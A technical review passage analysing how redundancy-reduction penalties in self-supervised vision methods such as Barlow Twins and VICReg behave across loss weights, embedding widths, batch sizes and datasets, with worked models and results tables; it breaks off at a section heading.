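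Zollikofer and colleagues also use "model collapse" for a failure unrelated to a large weight. With 64 images per batch, the two views give the ridge regression 128 rows. When the embedding has more than 128 features, the regression has more unknowns than equations, and the matrix in its formula has no inverse. It can then fit any batch exactly, even pure noise, so its error no longer measures redundancy. Training failed when the ridge penalty was absent or too small, but with a suitable penalty, batches of 64 reached 92.51%, close to the 92.96% for batches of 128. Hard whitening also fails when a batch has too few images.

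### Why a larger weight can leave the representation redundant

Zollikofer and colleagues point out that a stronger penalty does not necessarily reduce redundancy in the encoder's output, because the penalty acts on the embedding, which the projector computes from that output.

Hansen, Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Deciphering Barlow Twins*, show how much a projector can do by itself. Let $\bar h$ be the encoder's output for an image, averaged over all the random alterations, and let $S$ be the average of $\bar h \bar h^\top$ over images. With a linear projector $W$, the cross-correlation matrix before normalisation is

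$$\tilde C = W S W^\top$$

$S$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. If it also has no zero eigenvalues, some $W$ turns $\tilde C$ into the identity matrix. Such a $W$ exists for any encoder whose averaged outputs span the whole space, including one with random weights.

For example, suppose an encoder outputs two features of variance 1 with a correlation of 0.8, and each agrees perfectly between views. A projector that outputs $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{3.6}$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{0.4}$ produces two uncorrelated features of variance 1. The redundancy penalty on the embedding is zero at any weight, but the linear redundancy of the representation is still 0.64.

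Agreement between views is harder for a projector to produce on its own. Barlow Twins divides by the standard deviations, and Hansen and colleagues prove that the diagonal entries can then reach 1 only if every alteration of an image gives the same embedding. A projector can discard directions that differ between views, but it can't create agreement that the representation lacks. Hansen and colleagues conclude that dividing by the standard deviations, more than decorrelation, makes Barlow Twins useful for training an encoder.

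If they are right, a very large weight makes training favour a target that the projector can meet alone over one that needs the encoder's help. But their argument covers only what a projector could do, and there is some evidence against it. Zollikofer and colleagues found that deeper projectors left less linear and non-linear redundancy in the representation, for both Barlow Twins and SSLPM. If projectors mainly met the penalty without the encoder's help, deeper ones should have left more redundancy.

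### Does less redundancy mean better accuracy?

Zollikofer and colleagues compared runs of Barlow Twins and of SSLPM at different weights. Within each method, lower linear redundancy in the representation was fairly clearly linked to higher accuracy on all three datasets. With the other two measures, accuracy seemed to peak at an intermediate level. The overweighted runs had low accuracy, so they probably had more linear redundancy in the representation than the best runs, even though their embeddings had less.

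The link between redundancy and accuracy mostly disappears when different methods are compared. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, linear redundancy had no detectable linear relation to accuracy (p-values of 0.79 and 0.93). On ImageNet-100, the less redundant methods were more accurate, with p-values below 0.05 for both linear and non-linear redundancy.

Zollikofer and colleagues also observe that every method that beat SSLPM had a less redundant representation. They name BYOL, Barlow Twins, VICReg and NNCLR (a contrastive method that matches an image with its nearest neighbours), and take this as a sign that good methods reduce redundancy without being designed to, although Barlow Twins and VICReg are in fact designed to reduce it. NNCLR led by only 0.05 points on ImageNet-100, and had no lead when they tested the frozen encoder. The evidence for implicit reduction therefore comes largely from BYOL's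 results on the CIFAR sets.

De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) object in *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* that SSLPM, like Schmidhuber's original method, can achieve only mean independence, where the other features do not help to predict a feature's average value. Schmidhuber had noted that for real-valued features this falls short of full independence. In the Gaussian example above, $X$ and $Z$ do not help to predict $Y$, although they determine $Y^2$ exactly. De Plaen and colleagues therefore add a small probe network for each feature, which can transform the feature (by squaring it, say) before the predictor tries to predict it. They prove that, with sufficiently flexible networks, the game's optimum is full independence.

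They measured what remained with the squared distance correlation, which is zero only for independent features, and compared their method with others on ImageNet.

| Method | Squared distance correlation | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| De Plaen and colleagues | 0.022 | 65.3% |
| MoCo | 0.111 | 60.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 0.128 | 73.2% |
| VICReg | 0.130 | 73.2% |
| BYOL | 0.145 | 74.3% |
| DINO | 0.490 | 75.3% |

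MoCo is a contrastive method, and DINO trains a network to match the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself. Among the methods other than MoCo, accuracy rises with redundancy, the opposite of the pattern on ImageNet-100. The methods differ in many other ways, so the table can't show that redundancy helps, but it makes it hard to argue that the least redundant features are the best.

De Plaen and colleagues suggest that removing all dependence may leave information in a form that only a non-linear classifier can extract. In the exclusive-or table, for example, if the label is feature C, a linear classifier that has all three features gets every image right. Removing C eliminates all the redundancy, and A and B still determine the label, but a linear classifier can then get at most three of the four images right.

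The same penalty worked well in a supervised experiment. De Plaen and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise shapes in synthetic images where shape, texture, colour and number of objects varied independently. They then tested how well a nearest-neighbour classifier could identify each property from the learned features. Adding the penalty raised accuracy from 16.4% to 98.9% for colour and from 25.0% to 81.8% for texture. Accuracy barely changed for shape and stayed at 36% for number of objects. The labels required only shape, so the features had ample capacity to encode other properties of the image.

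Results from newer self-supervised methods are more favourable to reducing higher-order dependence. *Radial-VCReg* starts with a variance and covariance penalty and adds a term that pushes the lengths of the feature vectors towards those of a high-dimensional Gaussian. It reports consistent gains in performance and attributes them to reduced higher-order dependence. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) reports less dependence between pairs of features than VICReg, measured with a normalised version of the Hilbert-Schmidt criterion, which also detects non-linear relations. Both methods change the shape of the whole feature distribution, so a gain in accuracy may not come from the reduced dependence.

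## How the usable weight depends on width, batch size and data

Zbontar and colleagues chose their weight of 0.005 by a search on ImageNet. On other data, problems appear above 0.01 in one study, at 0.05 in another, and not at all up to 0.1 in a third. These numbers are hard to compare because the studies multiply different quantities by $\lambda$ and add the result to different losses.

### Three sweeps on other data

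Notton, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the sweep closest to the original setup, in *Efficient Self-Supervised Barlow Twins from Limited Tissue Slide Cohorts for Colonic Pathology Diagnostics*. They trained on microscope images of colon tissue using only the Barlow Twins loss, with 5,000 image patches per class, batches of 128 and embeddings of 4,096 features. The weight made little difference below 0.01, but training became very unstable above it. A larger weight also makes the gradient larger, so the instability does not necessarily mean that invariance was lost, and a lower learning rate might have stabilized some of these runs.

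*Barlow Graph Auto-Encoder for Unsupervised Network Embedding* works with graphs, such as networks of papers that cite one another, and the task is to predict a label for each node (a paper's subject, say). The method computes one embedding of a node from its immediate neighbours and another from a wider neighbourhood, and these take the place of the two views. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{recon}} + \beta L_{\text{cov}}$$

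The first term rewards embeddings from which a decoder can recover the graph's links. The second combines an invariance term with a redundancy penalty weighted by $\lambda$. The sweep tested $\lambda$ at 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05, with $\beta = 1$ and, for most datasets, 512 features. Results were best at 0.001 on some datasets and at 0.01 on others. Accuracy generally fell at 0.05.

The graph method's weight of 0.05 is effectively a fiftieth of the ImageNet setting. Barlow Twins sums the entries of its matrix, whereas the graph method averages the diagonal and off-diagonal entries separately. With 512 features, an off-diagonal entry therefore counts only 0.05/511, or about 0.0001, as much as a diagonal one. The shape of the penalty may explain why accuracy fell anyway. The penalty is $-\log(1-c)$, where $c$ is the sigmoid of the absolute covariance. A squared penalty flattens out as the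 covariance approaches zero, but this one still has a slope of 0.5 there, so it continues to shrink even tiny covariances.

(Accuracy also fell when $\beta$ was very large. That is poor evidence about redundancy, because $\beta$ multiplies the invariance term as well, and both then drown out the reconstruction loss.)

*Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* adds the penalty to a supervised loss, cross-entropy on class labels. A frozen image network and a frozen attention module turn each image into seven vectors, roughly one per object. Training adjusts only a small network that weighs these vectors and a linear projection with 768 outputs. The penalty is $\lambda/768$ times the sum of the squared off-diagonal correlations, and there is no invariance term. The scores below are averages over three runs, with ten classes and ten labelled examples of each. CGQA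 consists of composite images and COBJ of natural photographs.

| Weight | CGQA, unseen concepts | CGQA, all tests | COBJ, unseen concepts | COBJ, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.15% | 91.50% | 87.32% | 77.51% |
| 0.005 | 92.99% | 92.42% | 88.07% | 77.54% |
| 0.01 | 93.33% | 92.44% | 88.24% | 77.45% |
| 0.02 | 93.46% | 92.42% | 88.32% | 77.31% |
| 0.05 | 93.53% | 92.46% | 88.48% | 77.22% |
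| 0.1 | 93.52% | 92.49% | 88.56% | 77.14% |

On CGQA, a weight of 0.005 gives nearly all of the gain, and increasing it another twentyfold changes accuracy by about half a point. On COBJ, results on unseen concepts improve slightly, but the combined score drops slightly.

The penalty was large enough to matter. Without it, the average absolute correlation was 0.197, and at that level a weight of 0.1 would add at least 3.0 to the loss. This is more than the cross-entropy of guessing among ten classes (2.3).

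The same paper proves that the two losses need not conflict, which better explains the flat stretch. The cross-entropy depends only on the angles between embeddings, which stay the same when all the embeddings are rotated together. Some rotation always removes the correlations between features. For example, if two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two uncorrelated features with variances 1.8 and 0.2. The penalty is then zero, and the classifier is as good as before.

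The same rotation can be harmful in Barlow Twins, because the loss stretches the weak feature to variance 1, so any disagreement between views in that feature counts as much as disagreement in the strong one. The few-shot study also froze its image network, so no penalty weight could have damaged the network. Its results were flat for weights up to 0.1, but this is weak evidence for which weights are usable when Barlow Twins trains an encoder from scratch.

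### Width

The cross-correlation matrix of an embedding with $d$ features has $d$ diagonal entries and $d(d-1)$ off-diagonal ones, so a fixed weight penalizes redundancy more heavily, relative to lost invariance, in wider embeddings. With a weight of 0.005, the penalty for filling the embedding with copies of one invariant feature is 0.6 times the penalty for losing all invariance when $d = 128$, and 41 times when $d = 8{,}192$. To keep that ratio constant, the weight would have to be proportional to $1/(d-1)$, so 0.005 at 8,192 features would correspond to 0.32 at 128.

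The catch is that this rule assumes the typical correlation stays the same as the embedding grows. In the noisy-feature model of Barlow Twins, the damage depends on $\lambda(d-1)r^2$, and $(d-1)r^2$ can be as low as $d/k - 1$ when the signals fill $k$ dimensions. With $k = 1{,}916$, as before, the model gives these cross-view correlations:

| Features | $d/k - 1$ | Correlation at weight 0.005 | Correlation at weight 0.25 |
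|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 4,096 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 8,192 | 3.28 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 16,384 | 7.55 | 0.96 | 0.35 |

Extra width should therefore lower the largest usable weight but barely affect a run with a weight of 0.005. This fits the results of Zbontar and colleagues, who found that ImageNet accuracy rose with every increase in embedding width they tried at a fixed weight. The simple $1/d$ rule would make that result hard to explain.

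On colon tissue, Notton and colleagues got their best accuracy with 2,048 features when they used the standard random alterations, and with 8,192 when they used alterations designed for tissue, such as weaker colour shifts and vertical flips. They used the same kind of encoder in both cases, so the number of dimensions a network can usefully fill seems to depend on the images and on how the program alters them.

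The best weight can also depend on the data, even at a fixed width and batch size. Bandara, De Melo and Patel (2023), in *Guarding Barlow Twins Against Overfitting with Mixed Samples*, tried two weights, 1/128 and $1/d$. With 1,024 features and batches of 256, 1/128 (0.0078) was better on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, and $1/d$ (0.00098) was better on Tiny ImageNet, so no single formula in $d$ could have picked the better weight on all four datasets. The search covered only two values, and the runs used a modified method with an extra loss term.

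### Batch size

The program estimates every correlation from a batch of $N$ images. Even if two features are truly independent, their measured correlation is not exactly zero, and its square averages about $1/N$. With 8,192 features and 2,048 images, the squared off-diagonal entries therefore add up to about

$$\frac{8{,}192 \times 8{,}191}{2{,}048} = 32{,}764$$

for perfectly independent features. This contributes 164 to the loss at a weight of 0.005 and 8,191 at 0.25. For comparison, the invariance term is 8,192 when the two views are completely unrelated.

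It is tempting to conclude that at 0.25 sampling error swamps the invariance term. But a constant added to a loss has no effect on training, and this floor is very nearly constant. For Gaussian features with true correlation $\rho$, the expected square of the measured correlation is approximately

$$\rho^2 + \frac{(1-\rho^2)^2}{N} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \rho^2\Big(1 - \frac{2}{N}\Big)$$

No change to the network can remove the $1/N$ floor. The pressure on real correlations is only slightly weaker, multiplied by $1 - 2/N$, which is 0.999 for 2,048 images and 0.992 for 256. The floor also doesn't push the network away from invariance, because independent features have the same floor whether or not they agree between views.

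When Zbontar and colleagues cut the Barlow Twins batch to 256 images, the penalty's floor at a weight of 0.005 would have risen from 164 to 1,311, but accuracy barely changed. SimCLR's accuracy fell by about four points at the same batch size. Barlow Twins also does not invert a covariance matrix, so it avoids the failure of hard whitening when a batch has fewer images than features.

What can do harm is the randomness in the gradient. Leaving aside the standardisation, the gradient on one embedding value is

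$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z^A_{b,i}} = \frac{2}{N}\Big[-(1 - C_{ii})\,z^B_{b,i} + \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}\, z^B_{b,j}\Big]$$

If the features are independent, each $C_{ij}$ is a random number of typical size $1/\sqrt{N}$. Adding up about $d$ of them gives a random push of roughly $\lambda\sqrt{d/N}$ inside the brackets, which changes direction from batch to batch. (The sum also has a part that only rescales the feature, but the standardisation cancels it.) On the same scale, the invariance term pulls consistently, with a strength of about 0.04 on a feature whose cross-view correlation is 0.9.

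| Run | Features | Batch | Weight | Floor as a share of $d$ | Random push | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, usual settings | 8,192 | 2,048 | 0.005 | 2% | 0.010 | Works |
| ImageNet, small batch | 8,192 | 256 | 0.005 | 16% | 0.028 | Works |
| ImageNet, largest weight tested | 8,192 | 2,048 | 0.02 | 8% | 0.040 | Works |
| Colon tissue, usual settings | 4,096 | 128 | 0.0051 | 16% | 0.029 | Works |
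| Colon tissue, limit | 4,096 | 128 | 0.01 | 32% | 0.057 | Unstable above this |
| Hypothetical | 8,192 | 2,048 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.5 | Not tested |

The colon-tissue runs became unstable just beyond the largest push among the tested settings in this table. This is consistent with gradient noise as the cause, but 0.057 is not far above the 0.040 at which ImageNet training still worked, and the two setups differ in many other ways. The learning rate also matters, because smaller steps average the random pushes over more batches. Zbontar and colleagues searched for a new learning rate at every batch size, so their result shows only that small batches can work when the learning rate is retuned.

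### When longer training makes the features worse

Barlow Twins can also deteriorate during training, even at a fixed weight. Bandara and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10, with embeddings of 128 to 4,096 features, and tested the representation every five epochs with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Accuracy rose at first, then often began to fall after about 400 to 600 epochs, particularly with wide embeddings. SimCLR did not show this decline on CIFAR-10. Graph Barlow Twins declined similarly in the graph study, where its accuracy at predicting links often dropped by about 30% during training.

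Bandara and colleagues call the problem overfitting. They suggest that the network lowers the loss by memorising individual training images, and that Barlow Twins is prone to this because it compares features rather than images. The second part of this explanation is doubtful. Summed over all entries, diagonal ones included, the squared correlations can be rewritten as a sum over pairs of images:

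$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b,b'} \big(z^A_b \cdot z^A_{b'}\big)\big(z^B_b \cdot z^B_{b'}\big)$$

Two different images that look alike in both views therefore raise this sum, so Barlow Twins compares images with one another, though less directly than a contrastive loss does.

Their remedy, Mixed Barlow Twins, works as follows.

1. Blend the first view of each image with the second view of a randomly chosen image, pixel by pixel, in random proportions $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$.
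2. Compute the embedding of the blend.
3. Predict what it should be if blending the images simply blends their embeddings: $\alpha z + (1-\alpha)z'$.
4. Add a loss for the difference between the cross-correlations that this prediction implies and the ones the network actually produces.

The table shows accuracy after 1,000 epochs.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbour, Barlow Twins | Nearest neighbour, mixed | Linear probe, Barlow Twins | Linear probe, mixed |
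|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.92% | 91.14% | 90.88% | 93.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.93% | 61.71% | 66.15% | 71.98% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.66% | 40.52% | 46.86% | 50.59% |
| STL-10 | 84.78% | 87.55% | 87.93% | 91.10% |

With mixing, the decline disappeared, and another 1,000 epochs brought small further gains on most of these measures. On ImageNet, which has far more images to memorise, the best setting gained only 0.9 points after 300 epochs (72.2% against 71.3%).

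The training losses are the main reason to treat overfitting as a separate problem from an excessive weight. Plain Barlow Twins reached a lower value of its own loss than the mixed version did, but had worse features. When the weight is excessive, minimizing the loss reduces correlation even if views of the same training image agree less as a result. With overfitting, the network can satisfy both terms on the training images and fail only on new ones. Measuring agreement between views on both sets of images would distinguish the two problems. Agreement should be low on both sets if the weight is excessive, and high on the training images but lower on new ones if the network is overfitting.

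Bandara and colleagues did not report that measurement, so memorisation remains a plausible guess. The success of mixing doesn't confirm it, because blended images are also a stronger form of random alteration and could improve the features for that reason alone. They also did not compare the decline at different weights. If the decline starts earlier at larger weights, a sweep that tests every run only at epoch 1,000 could miss a weight that would have done well at epoch 400.

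## VICReg: how a covariance penalty can shrink the features

Unlike Barlow Twins, VICReg doesn't standardise the features before it computes the loss, and it penalises their covariance rather than their correlation. A network can lower the covariance of two features by making them less correlated or by making both smaller. Suppose two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Reducing the correlation to 0.05 cuts the covariance from 0.5 to 0.05. Dividing both features by 3.16 cuts the covariance by the same amount but leaves the correlation at 0.5.

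### The three terms

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, combined an invariance term, a variance term and a redundancy penalty. For $N$ images and $d$ features, the loss is

$$L = \frac{\lambda}{Nd}\sum_b \|z_b - z_b'\|^2 + \mu\,[V(Z) + V(Z')] + \nu\,[P(Z) + P(Z')]$$

$$V(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j \max\big(0,\ 1 - \sqrt{\text{Var}_j + \epsilon}\big), \qquad P(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

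(This version follows the paper's pseudocode. The paper's printed formula and the released code differ from it by constant factors, which turn out to matter.)

The variance term $V$ is a hinge that is zero for a feature whose standard deviation is at least 1 and rises linearly as the standard deviation falls below 1. The constant $\epsilon = 0.0001$ keeps the slope of the square root finite. The penalty $P$ is an own-view penalty because it uses the covariance matrix $C$ of a single view. With the default weights $\lambda = 25$, $\mu = 25$ and $\nu = 1$, and with 8,192 features, VICReg matched Barlow Twins on ImageNet.

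The four toy embeddings from the start show what each term does at the default weights.

| Embedding | Invariance | Variance | Covariance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete collapse | 0 | 49.5 | 0 | 49.5 |
| Dimensional collapse | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Loss of invariance | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The penalty for dimensional collapse is small here only because there are two features. With 8,192 copies of one feature of variance 1, the covariance part would be 16,382. The variance part can never exceed $2\mu = 50$, however wide the embedding is. A constant output therefore has a much lower loss than full-size copies in a wide embedding.

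### A model of one feature

Suppose all features have the same standard deviation $s$, no larger than 1, and every pair has a correlation $r$ that the network can't lower. Each covariance is $rs^2$. One view's share of the loss is then

$$\mu(1 - s) + a s^2 + \nu K s^4, \qquad K = (d-1)r^2$$

The middle part comes from the invariance term. If a feature has correlation $c$ between the two views, its average squared difference is $2(1-c)s^2$. Assigning half of this to each view and weighting it by $\lambda$ gives the coefficient $a = \lambda(1-c)$.

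Start with perfect agreement, so that $a = 0$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$s = \Big(\frac{\mu}{4\nu K}\Big)^{1/3}$$

or $s = 1$ if the formula gives more than 1. With $\mu = 25$, $d = 8{,}192$ and $r = 0.02$, $K$ is 3.28.

| Covariance weight $\nu$ | $s$ with $a = 0$ | $s$ with $c = 0.9$ ($a = 2.5$) | Covariance of a pair, $a = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.0066 |
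| 100 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.0014 |

The features start to shrink when the covariance weight $\nu$ reaches $\mu/4K$, about 1.9. Above that, every tenfold increase in the weight divides $s$ by 2.15. The correlation is 0.02 in every row, so the features are as redundant at a weight of 100 as at a weight of 1, although their covariance is 14 times smaller.

The model never collapses completely at a finite weight, because the slope of the covariance penalty shrinks in proportion to $s^3$ as $s$ approaches zero, while the hinge still pushes $s$ up with slope $\mu$. Reducing $s$ to 0.01 would require a weight of about two million.

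Early in training, correlations are probably much higher than 0.02. At the extreme of $r = 1$, $K$ is 8,191 and even the default weight gives $s = 0.09$. So features might shrink at first and grow back as the network learns to decorrelate them.

This shrinking comes from the choice of penalty. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues connect VICReg to an objective that favours a large determinant of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and prove that, under certain bounds, a diagonal matrix maximises it. If all $d$ features have the same standard deviation $s$, then $\log|\Sigma| = 2d\log s + \log|R|$, where $R$ is the correlation matrix. Decorrelating the features increases the determinant by raising $\log|R|$, but shrinking them decreases it by lowering $2d\log s$. VICReg instead penalises squared covariances, which get smaller in both cases.

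### When a linear probe can undo the shrinking

Dividing every feature by the same number loses no information. If $s$ drops from 1 to 0.27, a linear classifier with weights 3.7 times larger gives the same outputs. A nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions don't change either, because all distances shrink by the same factor. But a probe trained by gradient descent at a fixed learning rate would learn about 14 times more slowly, so a short evaluation could make the features look worse than they are.

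The shrinking may not affect the representation, because VICReg's projector (which Bardes and colleagues call an expander) ends in a linear layer with no normalisation after it. Multiplying that layer's weights by 0.27 shrinks the embedding without changing the encoder.

There are cases where no probe can recover the loss:

- The features shrink around a value other than zero until rounding removes the differences. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, neighbouring values near 0.75 are about 0.004 apart. The values of a feature with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.0005 would nearly all round to 0.75. Shrinking around zero is much safer, because the format keeps its relative precision there.
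- The signal shrinks but some noise does not. A probe that scales the feature back up scales the noise up too.
- The encoder never learns the information. Small embeddings produce small invariance gradients, and these shrink again on their way back through a scaled-down last layer.

The last of these is a failure of training rather than storage, and a large covariance weight could cause it even though the final loss has a good minimum.

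### Which settings failed

Bardes and colleagues trained VICReg for 100 epochs on ImageNet with different loss weights. The last two columns are calculations from the model above, extended to let the network add noise, rather than measurements.

| $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | $\nu$ | Linear probe | Model $s$ | Model $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Collapse | – | – |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | Collapse | – | – |
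| 0 | 25 | 1 | Collapse | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 57.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Collapse | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | Collapse | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Collapse | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 68.1% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 68.2% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 25 | 1 | 68.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 68.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two rows show complete collapse. Without the variance term, a constant embedding brings the remaining loss terms to zero, and Bardes and colleagues report that the representations immediately collapsed to a single vector. The covariance penalty did not prevent this because it does not push embeddings apart.

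The third row shows a different failure. The original table labels this run as invariance plus covariance, but its invariance weight is zero, so it used variance and covariance. A constant embedding would have a loss of 49.5, while white noise unrelated between views would have a loss of zero. Minimising the loss therefore favours losing invariance over complete collapse, although the paper uses the same word for both.

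With invariance and variance alone, the probe scored 57.5%, nearly the same as the 57.3% that Barlow Twins reached without its redundancy penalty. Adding the covariance penalty raised the score by 11 points. The penalty helped less where something else already decorrelated the features. When Bardes and colleagues added the variance term to BYOL, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 70.2%, but adding the covariance penalty as well lowered it to 69.5%. The variance term helped a SimSiam network without batch normalisation much more, raising its accuracy from 35.1% to 67.3%.

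To let the model add noise, as in the noisy-feature model of Barlow Twins, treat $c$ as the share of each feature's variance that is signal. Noise that is independent between features adds nothing to their covariance, so the loss becomes

$$\mu(1-s) + \lambda(1-c)s^2 + \nu K c^2 s^4$$

The network can now lower the penalty by shrinking its features or by making them less invariant, and the loss weights determine which option raises the other loss terms less. A weak hinge ($\mu = 1$, $\lambda = 10$) leads to shrinking, while a weak invariance term ($\lambda = 1$, $\mu = 10$) leads to noise. Every run that worked had full agreement and an $s$ of at least 0.73.

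That is a close match for a model with a single guessed correlation, but it doesn't fully explain the failures. Features at 0.42 of their normal size are not collapsed, and a probe could use them. Bardes and colleagues describe training as unstable when $\lambda$ and $\mu$ differ greatly, or when they are equal and $\nu$ is larger, so the network may never have reached the model's minimum. They did not report the spread of the features, the rank or the agreement between views for the collapsed runs.

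The rows with $\lambda = \mu$ also contain a rough sweep of the covariance weight. Multiplying all three weights by the same number only scales the loss, which matters little with the LARS optimiser, so the rows can be compared by rescaling them to $\lambda = \mu = 25$. On that scale, accuracy is 57.5% with a covariance weight of 0, 68.3% with 0.5, 68.6% with 1, 68.2% with 2.5 and 68.1% with 5, and the run with 25 collapsed.

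When Bardes and colleagues replaced covariance with correlation by standardising the embeddings before computing the loss, accuracy fell only from 68.6% to 68.4% at the default weights. We would expect this if the hinge already holds the features near a standard deviation of 1.

### Direct sweeps of the covariance weight

In their study of effective rank, Garrido and colleagues varied $\nu$ while fixing $\lambda$ and $\mu$ at 25. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs with 2,048 embedding features. They also ran linear probes on other datasets, including Stanford Cars, where the task is to tell car models apart.

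| $\nu$ | ImageNet, representation | ImageNet, embedding | Stanford Cars, representation | Effective rank of embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63.9% | 26.4% | 52.6% | 102 |
| 0.5 | 65.7% | 36.9% | 55.8% | 374 |
| 1 | 67.3% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 1,088 |
| 2 | 68.0% | 58.7% | 56.9% | 1,443 |
| 4 | 68.2% | 59.7% | 55.7% | 1,809 |
| 8 | 67.9% | 59.6% | 54.2% | 1,921 |
| 16 | 67.8% | 59.2% | 51.1% | 1,938 |

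None of these runs collapsed completely. With a low weight, the embedding used 102 of its 2,048 dimensions, which is severe dimensional collapse, yet the representation lost only about four points on ImageNet. With a high weight, it lost very little on ImageNet but nearly eight points on cars. Effective rank kept rising as the weight increased, so it didn't reflect the loss on cars. It also couldn't have been used to detect shrinking, because it doesn't depend on scale.

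Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations*, ran a second sweep, also on ImageNet with 2,048 features. As they varied the penalty's weight from 2 to 12, accuracy stayed between 66.2% and 66.7%. A larger weight did not reliably make the representation's features more independent of each other. Mialon and colleagues suggest that the projector may start to satisfy the penalty by itself, the concern Hansen and colleagues raised about Barlow Twins.

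These flat results are compatible with the collapse at a rescaled weight of 25. For a fixed $r$, the model's covariance penalty depends on $\nu(d-1)$. This product is about 33,000 for the largest weight that Garrido and colleagues tried, 41,000 for the largest rescaled weight that worked in the 2021 paper, and 205,000 for the weight that led to collapse. Nobody seems to have tested the range between the last two, where a direct sweep would be most useful.

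Garrido and colleagues also lowered the invariance weight, which did more damage. With $\lambda = 5$, $\mu = 25$ and $\nu = 4$, accuracy was 64.1% on ImageNet and 42.6% on cars. Relative to the invariance weight, the covariance penalty was only slightly stronger than in the $\nu = 16$ run, but the variance term was five times stronger. Both runs had an effective rank of about 1,938. In the model with $r = 0.02$, the features in the $\nu = 16$ run shrink to $s = 0.78$ but agree fully, while those in the $\lambda = 5$ run stay at full size but agree less, with $c = 0.76$. If the model is right, shrinking does less harm than losing agreement. The study measured neither $s$ nor $c$, so this explanation is only a guess.

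(Low rank has other causes too. With $\nu = 4$, raising the learning rate from 0.3 to 0.5 cut the effective rank from 1,809 to 101 and accuracy to 62.8%.)

Mialon and colleagues also used variance and covariance terms without an invariance term for independent component analysis, which aims to recover separate sources, such as overlapping voices, from recordings that mix them. They trained a linear encoder through a projector whose weights were randomly redrawn at every step rather than trained. The recovered sources had correlations of 0.999 with the true ones on synthetic data and 0.994 on audio. When they trained the projector as well, the method failed. With a nonlinear encoder, the outputs looked independent but held little information about the sources until they added a loss term for reconstructing the input from the encoder's output. A variance and covariance penalty can evidently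 be enough when the network has little freedom to satisfy it in a useless way, but a ResNet-50 with a trained projector has plenty of that freedom.

### Variance or standard deviation in the hinge

The hinge prevents the features from shrinking to constants. Bardes and colleagues called it crucial to apply the hinge to the standard deviation rather than the variance. They argued that the gradient of the variance goes to zero as a feature approaches a constant, so a hinge on the variance would stop counteracting the shrinkage when the feature is close to collapse.

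Dizayee (2026), in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, tested this. The two hinges are

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 - \sqrt{\text{Var}_j + \epsilon}\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max\big(0,\ 1 - \text{Var}_j\big)$$

The code reimplements an example from *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (EB-JEPA, 2026). Dizayee trained a ResNet-18 with 1,024 embedding features for 300 epochs, using three random seeds per setting. In the main grid, the invariance weight was 1 and the covariance weight was 100, and only the hinge and its weight $\mu$ changed. The accuracies come from a linear probe trained alongside the encoder on CIFAR-10.

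| $\mu$ | Hinge on variance | Hinge on standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | – | 18.6% (collapsed) |
| 0.01 | – | 76.6% |
| 0.1 | 18.0% (collapsed) | 82.9% |
| 0.35 | 17.6% (collapsed) | – |
| 0.4 | 84.8% | – |
| 0.5 | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| 1 | 89.5% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 86.6% | 87.7% |
| 100 | Diverged | Diverged |

At the default weight of 1, the variance hinge and the standard-deviation hinge perform practically equally, so a hinge on the variance can work. Both collapse when the weight is too small, but the variance hinge collapses at weights 35 to 130 times higher. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, where the variance hinge collapsed at 0.3 and survived at 0.4. The standard-deviation hinge collapsed at 0.003 and survived at 0.01, though its accuracy at 0.01 was only 35.7%, compared with 63.8% at the default weight.

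Collapsed runs scored above the 10% expected from guessing because the encoder's outputs for different images still differed slightly. Accuracy with no variance term was 18.8%, about the same as in the collapsed runs. Reruns of one seed in 32-bit precision collapsed and survived at the same loss weights as before, so rounding didn't cause the thresholds.

A run just above the threshold can look collapsed for a long time. Its accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a collapsing run until about epoch 35 at $\mu = 0.4$ with the variance hinge, and until about epoch 50 at $\mu = 0.01$ with the standard-deviation hinge. Anyone who stops runs early to save computing time could easily discard one that would have reached 77% accuracy.

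### Where the two thresholds come from

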